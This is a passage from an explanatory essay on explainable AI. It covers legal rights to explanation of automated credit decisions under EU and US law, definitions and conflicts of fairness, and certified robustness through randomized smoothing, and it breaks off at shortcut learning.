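Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are most concerned about the fourth purpose, authority. Reasons make people more willing to accept a decision, and explanations of AI decisions can have that effect even when they are poor. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with a justification that contained no information. They also point out that language models can write convincing explanations of wrong answers. A refused applicant who receives a fluent letter may drop a complaint that would have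 succeeded. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues infer that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit that they have no alternative to offer. Their objections are strong against a right that a company can satisfy with any plausible text, but weaker against a right to the real grounds for a decision, backed by a regulator or court that can check them. If nobody can find the real grounds, the applicant still has a claim to them, and that is an argument against leaving the decision to the model.

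The paper lists companies' own objections: explanations may expose trade secrets or other people's data, and may help people game the system. For example, a loan applicant who knows that a debt of £2,500 is low enough could borrow £7,500 from a relative, pay their debt down to that level for a week and apply again. The bank would then approve a loan that is as risky as before. Gaming the system is harder when the explanation concerns something difficult to fake, such as five years in the same job.

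### EU data protection law

In the EU, the applicant's case would come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 because it involves personal data and a computer's decision. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

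The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person have a human intervene, express a view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide this information without being asked.

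Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that there is such a right. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

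Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to disclose more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been weighted equally. The score suggested very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand. In 2019 the court ruled that the firm had told her too little. The firm disclosed nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so CK challenged their decision in another court.

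The second Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what CK should receive. The expert's list included

- the personal data that the firm had used,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value that the formula gave CK for each factor, and
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the firm to hand over the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

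The CJEU began with the wording of Article 15, which varies between languages. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant", and the English "meaningful" can suggest both that the information is intelligible and that it is worth having. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information, reasoning that people cannot make full use of their right to contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The court therefore held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of the result it reached about them.

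Even if its model is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. For a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed for automated decisions eight years earlier.

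The words "actually applied" mean that the company must give what the ISO/IEC draft calls the rationale, not a justification that the model never used. If the company's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had shown her, as the Austrian court suspected, the company had to explain the difference.

It is less clear how complete the explanation must be. Suppose the bank sends an EU applicant the three figures it used and adds that a debt of £2,500 would have been low enough. The applicant can check the figures and contest the decision, but still doesn't know that the model subtracts 8 points for having both a low income and a high debt. A court might accept the letter, since the CJEU allows explanations of this kind. Or the court might decide that the penalty is one of the principles actually applied and that the bank should have mentioned it. The CJEU left such judgements to national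 courts.

CK also wanted to verify what the firm told her. The CJEU pointed out that people have a separate right to see the data a company holds about them, including any profile it has generated. CK could therefore check the inputs and the result. If the firm considers the rest of the information a trade secret, or if it contains other people's data, the firm must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

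These rights apply only to automated decisions, so a company might try to avoid them by having one firm calculate the score and another make the decision. The CJEU had largely closed that gap in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports the court's holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter a contract. A decision could still fall outside Article 22 if a loan officer really weighs the whole application, treating the score as one factor among several.

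In August 2026, the European Parliament was still considering a separate draft law to amend the GDPR, according to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026).

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's use must be listed in Annex III, and critical infrastructure is excluded. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the list includes assessments of people's creditworthiness.

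The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not on its developer. If the bank had bought its model from a software company, the applicant would still ask the bank for an explanation. The bank would have to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not mention the algorithm, the model's parameters or any particular explanation method.

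Suppose a loan officer reads the model's score, looks at the file and refuses the loan. If the officer merely followed the score, a court would probably treat the refusal as an automated decision, and the GDPR's rules on such decisions would apply. If the officer weighed the case independently, Article 86 of the AI Act could apply instead. The applicant would then learn how much the score influenced the officer, which an explanation of the model alone could not show.

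The two rights overlap less than this may suggest, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 gives way whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation applies. According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the new right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines under which companies would explain such decisions without being asked and give reasons for any refusal. A person who suspected a breach after reading the explanation could complain to the authorities under Article 85.

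It is uncertain when people can start using Article 86. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but only days earlier the EU had postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the main duties that follow from that classification, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the amendment partly to delays in the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

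On a literal reading, the right has applied since August 2026. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists. The bank could reply that the right covers only *high-risk* systems, and that the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

Article 111 also helps the bank. If an organisation's high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to that organisation only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private bank that leaves its existing model unchanged might never have to give explanations under Article 86. In December 2026, an applicant would have a much stronger case under the GDPR than under the Act.

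The AI Act also uses the word "transparency" for duties that a company can meet without explaining any output. Kowalski explains that, since August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and has required organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, by contrast, the CJEU treated an intelligible explanation as part of what the GDPR's transparency rules require.

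### Refused credit in the United States

American lenders have to give reasons for denying an application, whether a person or a model made the decision. This fits Scott Robbins's argument that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and not on the use of AI. The lenders' duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. In its official interpretation of Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, states that a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a denial. The regulation doesn't set a fixed number of reasons.

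The reasons must be specific. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a trade association guide, quotes the rule that a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a score that was too low. The bank could not write "you scored 37 and needed 60", although that would be true. But lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

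The refused applicant might therefore receive a letter listing "existing debt" and "income", the two figures to which SHAP gave negative contributions. That would be enough to make the applicant check the debt and perhaps discover the mistake in the credit file. The applicant would not learn that a debt of £2,500 would have been low enough. A lender can comply without disclosing the model's weights, its thresholds or even whether a factor helped or hurt the application.

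The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. The first, from 2022, addressed lenders who use complex algorithms, including AI, in any part of a credit decision. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* lists it among the guidance the regulator has since withdrawn. The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), addressed whether such lenders may rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms. The regulation's wording already limits that practice, because the lender must disclose the principal reason for the refusal, and a ticked box may not match it.

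The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the 2022 circular among them, and a list from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) includes the later one. According to Krieg DeVault's summary, the regulator's position was that it should reissue even lawful guidance only if doing so was necessary to reduce compliance burdens.

Withdrawing a circular does not repeal the regulation it interprets, so lenders still have to state their principal reasons. But they no longer have current guidance from the regulator on how to do so when the model is complex. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

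### What the applicant would receive

The same refusal could lead to three different letters, depending on the duty. The wording below is illustrative and does not account for differences in currency or the uncertainty about when Article 86 applies.

| Duty | A letter that might satisfy it | Must the applicant see the model's workings? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | "Our model used your income of £30,000, your debt of £10,000 and your five years in the job. With a debt of £2,500, we would have approved the loan." | Not the full algorithm. An authority or court decides about trade secrets. |
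| AI Act, Article 86 | "A model scored your application. Our loan officer considered the score and your file, and refused the loan mainly because of your debt and income." | Article 86 does not mention them. |
| US Regulation B | "Principal reasons: existing debt; income." | No. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. |

None of these duties requires the bank to return to its scorecard. It may keep using a model that nobody can follow, provided it can find out which facts led to each refusal. For a model with three inputs, it can do this by changing one input at a time and watching the score. With hundreds of interacting inputs, the bank would depend on post-hoc methods. It would then need some assurance that these methods had identified the real grounds, because an applicant given persuasive reasons that the model never used would contest the wrong thing.

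## Fairness: what outcome statistics show and what explanations add

Baker and Xiang claim that fairness requires explanations. In their example, SHAP or LIME shows that an applicant's gender contributed most to the refusal of a home loan. They call this "a clear bias that must be corrected". But a bank can also look for bias without explaining any decision, by counting how many people its model approves and refuses in each group. Several standard definitions of fairness use only such counts.

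### Four definitions of fairness

Definitions of fairness usually refer to a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex or race on which a decision should not discriminate. Popoola and Sheppard set out several definitions, including the four below, which are applied here to loans and two groups, A and B. P(approved | A) is the probability that a member of group A is approved.

- *Demographic parity*: the model approves the same share of both groups, so P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).
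- *Equalized odds*: among people who would repay, the model approves the same share of both groups, so P(approved | A, repays) = P(approved | B, repays). The same must hold among people who would not repay.
- *Predictive parity*: among approved applicants, the same share of both groups repay, so P(repays | A, approved) = P(repays | B, approved).
- *Counterfactual fairness*: the model would have made the same decision about a person if that person had belonged to the other group.

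The first three are group criteria, which the bank can check by counting. Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals and is harder to test. The bank would have to change "woman" to "man" on the application form, along with anything else that might have been different if the applicant had been a man, such as her job and income. To do that, it needs a theory of what a person's sex influences.

### A case without any explanation

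Suppose the bank runs a trial in which it lends to 200 applicants, 100 from each group, regardless of their scores. It can then compare the model's decisions with whether each applicant repaid, even for those the model would have refused.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who repaid | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, approved by the model | 50 | 30 |
| Applicants who did not repay | 40 | 60 |
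| Of these, approved by the model | 10 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 10 of 60 (17%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Other applicants approved | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Approved applicants who repaid | 50 of 60 (83%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The ratio of the approval rates is 40/60, or 0.67, so an applicant from group B is two-thirds as likely to get a loan as one from group A. The model fails all three group criteria. Both kinds of error favour group A, because the model refuses fewer creditworthy applicants from that group and approves more applicants who are not creditworthy.

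With so few people, the difference between 17% and 25% could easily be due to chance, although the gap in approval rates probably isn't. The bank could settle the matter with a larger trial, without knowing anything about how the model calculates its scores.

### Why the group criteria conflict

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who would repay, which is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. When base rates differ, no model that approves anyone can satisfy all three group criteria.

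To see why, call the base rate p, the share of creditworthy people whom the model approves t, and the share of other people whom it approves f. A group's approval rate is

t × p + f × (1 − p).

Under equalized odds, t and f are the same for both groups, so the approval rates differ by (t − f) × (0.6 − 0.4). The difference is zero only if t equals f, which means the model is as likely to approve people who won't repay as people who will. Such a model would be useless, and it would still fail predictive parity, because the share of approved applicants who repay in each group would equal that group's base rate.

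The table shows three models that the bank might prefer to its own.

| Approved in A | Approved in B | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 who repay, 8 who don't | 32 who repay, 12 who don't | No: 56% and 44% | Yes | No: 86% and 73% |
| 40 who repay, 10 who don't | 40 who repay, 10 who don't | Yes: 50% each | No: refuses 20 of 60 creditworthy people in A and none in B | Yes: 80% each |
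| 60 who repay, 0 who don't | 40 who repay, 0 who don't | No: 60% and 40% | Yes | Yes |

Even the last model, which predicts perfectly, approves more of group A. Whether that is fair depends on why fewer people in group B would repay and on whether the bank should do anything about that difference. The conflict between the criteria follows from the counts alone, so explaining the model would not remove it. Somebody has to decide which criterion matters most for this kind of loan.

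### What the counts leave open

The bank now knows there is a gap, but not what causes it. Suppose the model never sees which group an applicant belongs to, but does see their postcode, and most of group B live in a few districts. Postcode could then be a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. The model might subtract points for those districts, or it might ignore postcode and refuse more of group B because their incomes are lower. The counts could be the same in both cases.

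To find out, the bank could give all 200 applicants the same postcode and score them again. If approvals in group B rose from 40 to 52 while those in group A stayed at 60, postcode would account for 12 of the 20 percentage points in the gap. This test would give the bank a simple explanation of the model's behaviour without SHAP or LIME. The bank could also retrain the model without postcodes, but that might close less of the gap because the new model could rely more on another proxy, such as the applicant's employer.

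Knowing the cause of the gap doesn't show whether it is justified. The postcode penalty was mainly keeping out good borrowers if 8 of the 12 newly approved people would repay, but mainly bad risks if only 2 would. Even then, there may be a case against using postcodes: if people in those districts are poor partly because lenders refused their parents, the penalty harms them again. The bank can learn from an explanation that names postcode that it faces this question, but the answer depends on history and moral judgement.

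The bank can also act without knowing the cause. It could lower the pass mark for group B until the two groups' approval rates, or one of their error rates, matched. Explanations are therefore not strictly necessary for outcome fairness. But this approach would treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. If postcode is the problem, removing it may be a better fix, and the bank would only know to do that if it had looked for the cause.

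### What LIME added in a study of young offenders

One study that Baker and Xiang cite shows how outcome statistics and explanations can work together. *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (Miron, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) used data on 855 people in Catalonia who had committed crimes between the ages of 12 and 17. Of these, 321 reoffended by the end of 2015. Professionals had assessed all of them with SAVRY, a structured checklist of six protective factors and 24 risk factors, such as substance abuse and rejection by peers.

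The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict who would reoffend. Some models used the SAVRY items, some used demographic data and criminal history, and some used both. On average, the models ranked offenders slightly better than the checklist's total score or the experts' judgement did, with an AUC about 0.04 higher.

The models were also less fair. To compare groups, Miron and colleagues divided one group's error rate by the other's and treated a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2 as a warning sign. When logistic regression had access to demographic data and criminal history, men were three or four times as likely as women to be wrongly labeled future reoffenders. *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same data, reported that among people who did not reoffend, foreigners were almost twice as likely as Spaniards to be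 rated high risk by the models. The checklist's total score produced neither gap.

The error rates had already revealed the bias in these models, although Baker and Xiang write that LIME was "essential in revealing the bias". The researchers who trained the models had also traced part of the problem to the inputs without LIME, by comparing models trained on different sets of features. Models that used only the SAVRY items had smaller gaps.

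LIME did show which inputs the models relied on when they had access to all of them. Sex, nationality, province of residence and criminal history ranked near the top for both models the researchers examined, a logistic regression and a neural network. The researchers could have read this from the logistic regression's weights, but they could not easily have read it from the neural network without LIME.

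LIME was most useful for comparing two repairs that the researchers tried. In the data, 40% of the men and 20% of the women reoffended, as did 46% of the foreigners and 32% of the Spaniards. One repair added cases to the training data until the groups reoffended at the same rate. The other re-encoded the data to remove information about group membership. Neither worked reliably, but where they worked, they reduced the gaps by similar amounts. LIME's explanations suggested that they did so in different ways. After the first repair, the models still relied heavily on sex, nationality and criminal history. After the second, the ten most important inputs were all SAVRY items, such as attitudes and family problems.

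This difference matters to a young offender, who may be able to stop taking drugs but can't change nationality or past convictions. It could not have been found from the error rates alone. However, the order of the ten inputs after the second repair means little. For logistic regression, when the repair targeted sex, their importance scores ranged only from about 121 to 123, while each varied by about 23 between repeated runs. The second repair also reduced accuracy more, lowering the AUC by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.01 for the first.

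The error rates also revealed two problems with the repairs, neither of which would appear in a list of important inputs. Part of the improvement for foreigners came from making more mistakes about Spaniards, and balancing the data for foreigners as a whole still left people from the Maghreb at a disadvantage.

### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, mentions a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that addressed explainability also addressed fairness. This shows that people want both, but it doesn't show that fairness depends on explanations, as is commonly thought, or the reverse.

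In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) examined the arguments behind this idea. They selected 122 articles from 1,003 records found by September 2022, then followed citations to bring the total to 175. They sorted the articles' claims into seven types and raised objections to each.

| Claim | Main objections |
|---|---|
| Explanations help to achieve fairness in general. | Fairness has several conflicting meanings. Error rates can show that a model meets a formal criterion without any explanation, and people can understand a model and still find it unfair. |
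| People can use explanations to report whether a model is formally fair. | The importance of sex or race in a model does not determine whether it meets a group criterion. |
| People can use explanations to find the sources of unfairness. | The result depends on how they define unfairness, and often on untested assumptions about causes. |
| People can use explanations to reduce unfairness. | Removing the influence of a protected attribute can make predictions worse for a disadvantaged group. |
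| Explanations help people to judge whether a system is fair. | Explanations can mislead people, even when nobody intends it. Auditors who care only about outcomes may not need them. |
| Explanations make people see a system as fairer. | This is not a good aim in itself, because people may come to trust an unfair system. |
| People can use explanations to apply their own ideas of fairness. | Common methods give them poor guidance, and people may follow bad advice or reject good advice. |

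The objection to the second claim is especially important because developers often use SHAP or LIME to check whether a model relies on a protected attribute. Deck and colleagues explain that low importance for that attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness. In the loan example, the bank's model isn't given applicants' group membership, so a correct explanation assigns it no importance, yet the groups' approval rates still differ by 20 percentage points. Conversely, a model that approves half of each group may have to use group membership, because the base rates differ.

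The same point complicates Baker and Xiang's home loan example. If SHAP shows that gender lowered an applicant's score, the bank learns that the model uses gender. That may be all it needs to know if the law forbids this, although it could also have found out from the list of inputs. Where the law allows it, using a protected attribute can sometimes make a model fairer. Deck and colleagues give the example of a college that uses test scores to predict how well applicants will do. Some families can afford training and a second attempt at the test, so the same score may mean different things for different groups. A model that ignores this could underrate applicants who could take the test only once.

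Explanations can make a model look fairer than it is. Whoever chooses the explanation may have an interest in what it leaves out, as with the bank's letters to refused applicants. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment which suggested that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to expose an unfair decision.

These objections are strong against claims that explanations guarantee fairness or that fairness is impossible without them. They are weaker when a developer uses an explanation to form a suspicion and then checks it by other means. The survey covers researchers' claims, not how often explanations led to fairer systems, so it can't show how useful such suspicions are. Deck and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are one tool among many, and ask researchers to specify which method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and who benefits.

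### The same outcome on different grounds

So far, fairness has meant outcome fairness, which depends on who receives which decisions and errors. *Procedural fairness* depends on the grounds and process behind those decisions. Popoola and Sheppard illustrate the difference with two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. A model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income.

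Suppose the bank's scorecard gives group A the usual 1 point for each £1,000 of income and deducts 2 points for each £1,000 of debt. For group B, it gives only 0.9 points and deducts 3. Two applicants each have an income of £50,000, a debt of £5,000 and four years in their job.

| | Applicant from A | Applicant from B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 20 | 20 |
| Income | +50 | +45 |
| Debt | −10 | −15 |
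| Years in job | +12 | +12 |
| Score | 72 | 62 |

Both pass the mark of 60, so approval counts show no difference between them. But if each had owed £6,000, the applicant from group A would have scored 70 and the one from group B only 59. With enough applicants near the pass mark, this difference in scoring would show up in the approval rates. The bank could hide its effect on those rates by giving group B extra points for time in the job. The approval and error rates might then match, even though people in group B with debts were still refused loans that people in group A with the same figures would have received.

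Popoola and Sheppard propose a condition that rules this out. Let x stand for the features that are relevant to the decision, and E for the explanation that a person receives. The explanations are fair if, for every x,

P(E | x, A) = P(E | x, B).

The condition requires the mix of explanations to be the same in both groups among people with the same relevant features. It compares mixes because people who share those features may differ in other ways and so receive different explanations. The explanations for the two applicants above violate the condition because the same income and debt count differently for each applicant.

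Whether a model meets the condition depends heavily on which features count as relevant. Suppose 100 people in each group have the same income, debt and years in the job, and a bad postcode appears among the model's reasons for 10 people in group A and 60 in group B. The model violates the condition if postcode is not a relevant feature. If it is relevant, the bank compares only people with the same postcode, and the violation may disappear. Popoola and Sheppard exclude proxies for the protected attribute from the relevant features, but a postcode can be both a proxy and a useful predictor of repayment. Somebody still has to decide whether the bank may use it, as with outcome fairness.

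Another weakness is that the condition applies to the explanations, not the model itself. If the bank told every applicant only "we considered your finances", the explanations would be the same in both groups even if the model treated the groups very differently. The condition therefore tests procedural fairness only if the explanations are faithful to the model.

Procedural fairness is nevertheless the strongest reason so far to think that fairness requires explanations. Nobody can check that a model judges people on the same grounds without finding out what the grounds are, and an account of the grounds is an explanation. The scorecard provides one without any post-hoc method, because anyone can see whether it has two sets of weights. Deck and colleagues similarly suggest that only explanations tied to a model's own structure, such as those of an interpretable list of rules, may accurately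 show its procedure.

The grounds for a decision are only one part of a fair procedure. Deck and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerald Leventhal's six components of procedural fairness: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias and correctability. An explanation may help expose bias, but correctability requires an appeals process. An applicant with a mistake in their credit file needs an explanation and also someone at the bank who can change the decision.

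### What an auditor can certify

An outside auditor often cannot see a model's weights and can only submit applications and look at the results. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation method with only this access can certify that a model meets their fairness condition. They sketch a proof that any such method produces the same explanations for some fair model and some unfair one. An auditor who had only those explanations could not tell which of the two models the bank was using.

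The argument assumes that a model may treat the auditor's queries differently from real applications. This is a serious possibility when a company wants to pass an audit, but not every model does this. The argument would no longer apply if the auditor could ensure that the answers came from the model in use and that it treated the queries like any other application. Query-based tests can still be useful, because the result concerns proof that a model is fair. If an auditor finds that the same debt lowers group B's scores more, that is evidence of unfairness, even though finding no difference would not prove that the model is fair.

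Outcome statistics have the same weakness if the auditor calculates them from test queries. But an auditor with the bank's records can count the decisions real applicants received, however the model behaves when someone tests it. That gives approval rates a practical advantage over explanations, although the bank still won't know which refused applicants would have repaid.

Popoola and Sheppard identify a further problem that better access to the model would not entirely solve. Their condition concerns how an explanation would change if a person belonged to another group, but each real person belongs to only one. An auditor can match similar people from the two groups, but they may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Alternatively, the auditor can change only the group on a single application. If the model doesn't take group as an input, this test never shows a difference, even if the model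 relies on postcode instead. A better test requires assumptions about how group membership affects the other features, and the need for such assumptions also makes counterfactual fairness hard to test.

### When explanations serve some groups better than others

Two groups can have the same refusal rate while their members face very different obstacles to approval. Suppose refused applicants score 55 on average in group A and 45 in group B. On the original scorecard, the average refused applicant would have to pay off £2,500 of debt to reach 60 in group A, and £7,500 in group B. Counterfactual explanations show this difference, which error rates omit because they count both applicants simply as refusals.

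Explanations can also be less accurate for one group than for another. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on four datasets, which were used to predict whether adults earned more than $50,000, whether law students passed the bar exam, whether patients died in intensive care and whether defendants reoffended. For each dataset, the researchers trained a neural network and a logistic regression, then used methods such as LIME to fit simpler models that imitated them. One of their measures, *fidelity*, was how often the simpler model gave the same prediction as the original.

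The gaps were large for two of the neural networks and negligible for the other models. When LIME explained the neural network that predicted bar exam results, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. If the average were 90%, the simple model's prediction would differ from the original model's for nearly a third of that group. For the neural network that predicted income, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. For the neural networks on the other two datasets and for every logistic regression, the gaps were at most 2.4 points.

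SHAP showed no gaps between groups when it used all the features, because its contributions then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, which people often do to keep an explanation short. The minority group did not always get the worst explanations, so a developer can't assume which group is at risk.

Such gaps can distort an audit. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that if an auditor measures demographic parity on the simple model instead of the original, the error in the result equals the difference between the two groups' average errors. In the loan example, the bank's model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose the simple model also approves 60% of group A but approves 50% of group B. The auditor would report a gap of 10 percentage points when the true gap is 20. The simple model could match the bank's model's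 decisions for most people and still give this misleading result.

Making the original model fairer doesn't reliably solve the problem. After Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the bar exam network to reduce differences between racial groups, the fidelity gap for one kind of simple model, a small decision tree, fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But on a second measure, which uses the AUC to compare how the two models rank people, the gap was 7.0 points, no better than the 5.8 before. Training the simple models to do better on difficult cases or under-represented groups helped only in some settings. Because a good average can hide poor explanations for the people most likely to need them, the bank would have to check fidelity separately for each group, as it does with approval rates.

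## Robustness: testing, proof and explanation

A model is robust if it keeps behaving correctly despite disturbed inputs, attacks or changing conditions. Baker and Xiang argue that explanations help developers measure and improve robustness. How much explanations help depends on the threat.

- *Small disturbances* happen by accident. A camera adds noise to a photograph, or a clerk types £30,100 instead of £30,000.
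- *Deliberate attacks* come from people who search for a change that will fool the model. An *adversarial example* is an input that resembles a normal one but that the model gets wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a loan applicant who wins approval by claiming two more pets than she owns.
- *New conditions* arise when, for example, a hospital uses a diagnostic model that learned from other hospitals' patients and scanners.

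Attackers often use small disturbances too, such as changes to a photograph that nobody would notice, so a guarantee against every small disturbance would also stop those attacks. Testing can't provide that guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that a test shows only that a specific attack failed, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

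### A proof that needs no explanation

For a simple model, anyone can prove robustness with a little arithmetic. The average applicant scores 64 on the bank's scorecard, four points above the pass mark, and each £1,000 of debt lowers the score by two points. An error of up to £2,000 in the recorded debt therefore can't turn this approval into a refusal.

Nobody can do the same sum for a large neural network. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem with *randomized smoothing*, a technique that others had proposed and for which they proved the best possible guarantee. It wraps the existing "base" model in a new "smoothed" one, which classifies a picture as follows:

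1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the base model on each copy and count its answers.
3. Return the most common answer, or abstain if it has no clear lead.

Certifying the answer takes more copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to estimate how often the base model gives it. Let p be a cautious lower bound on the probability of the top answer, and q an upper bound on the probability of any other. The smoothed model's answer cannot change as long as the change to the picture is smaller than the radius

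R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, p is 0.99 and q is 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attacker could alter 1,000 pixel values by about 9 steps each, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and stay within a radius of 1.16. If 0.99 were only the share of the 100,000 copies that received the top answer, the cautious bound would be about 0.989 and the radius just under 1.15.

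The proof works by considering the worst base model that could have produced these counts. When an attacker alters the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. For a small change, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the base model's answers can't differ much. The worst case is a model whose boundary between answers is a flat surface lying directly across the attacker's path. For that model, a change of size d reduces the probability of the top answer to

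Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d / σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, the top answer's share falls from 99% to 91% after a change of 0.5, to 63% after a change of 1, and to 50% at 1.16, where it loses its majority. Any other base model with the same counts does at least as well.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base model, so developers can use it without looking inside the model or knowing why it gave any of its answers. They can therefore both create and confirm robustness to small disturbances without an explanation, which is a counterexample to Baker and Xiang's claim.

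The guarantee lowers accuracy because the base model has to classify very noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each radius, the table gives the best model's accuracy without an attack and the share of test pictures it classified correctly with a certificate of at least that radius.

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack | Noise (σ) |
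|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so a company that runs the base model alone has no guarantee. It also depends on random samples, and Cohen and colleagues accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that a certificate would be wrong. With noise of 0.5, the certified radius could not be much above 1.9, even if all 100,000 copies received the same answer.

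Many harmless changes fall outside the radius. Moving a detailed photograph a few pixels to the left alters most of its pixel values, but a person would see the same scene. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that adapts the noise to certify regions of other shapes, and results showing the technique's limits.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong. It doesn't show what the answer depends on. Suppose a model recognises a disease by a white stamp that one hospital prints on its X-rays. Erasing a stamp of 20 by 20 pixels from a black background is a change of size 20, far larger than any radius in the table. The model could have a certificate for every X-ray from that hospital and still fail at another hospital that uses a different stamp.

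### Right for the wrong reason

Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a model relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in its training data but has no real connection to it. They call such models "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs.

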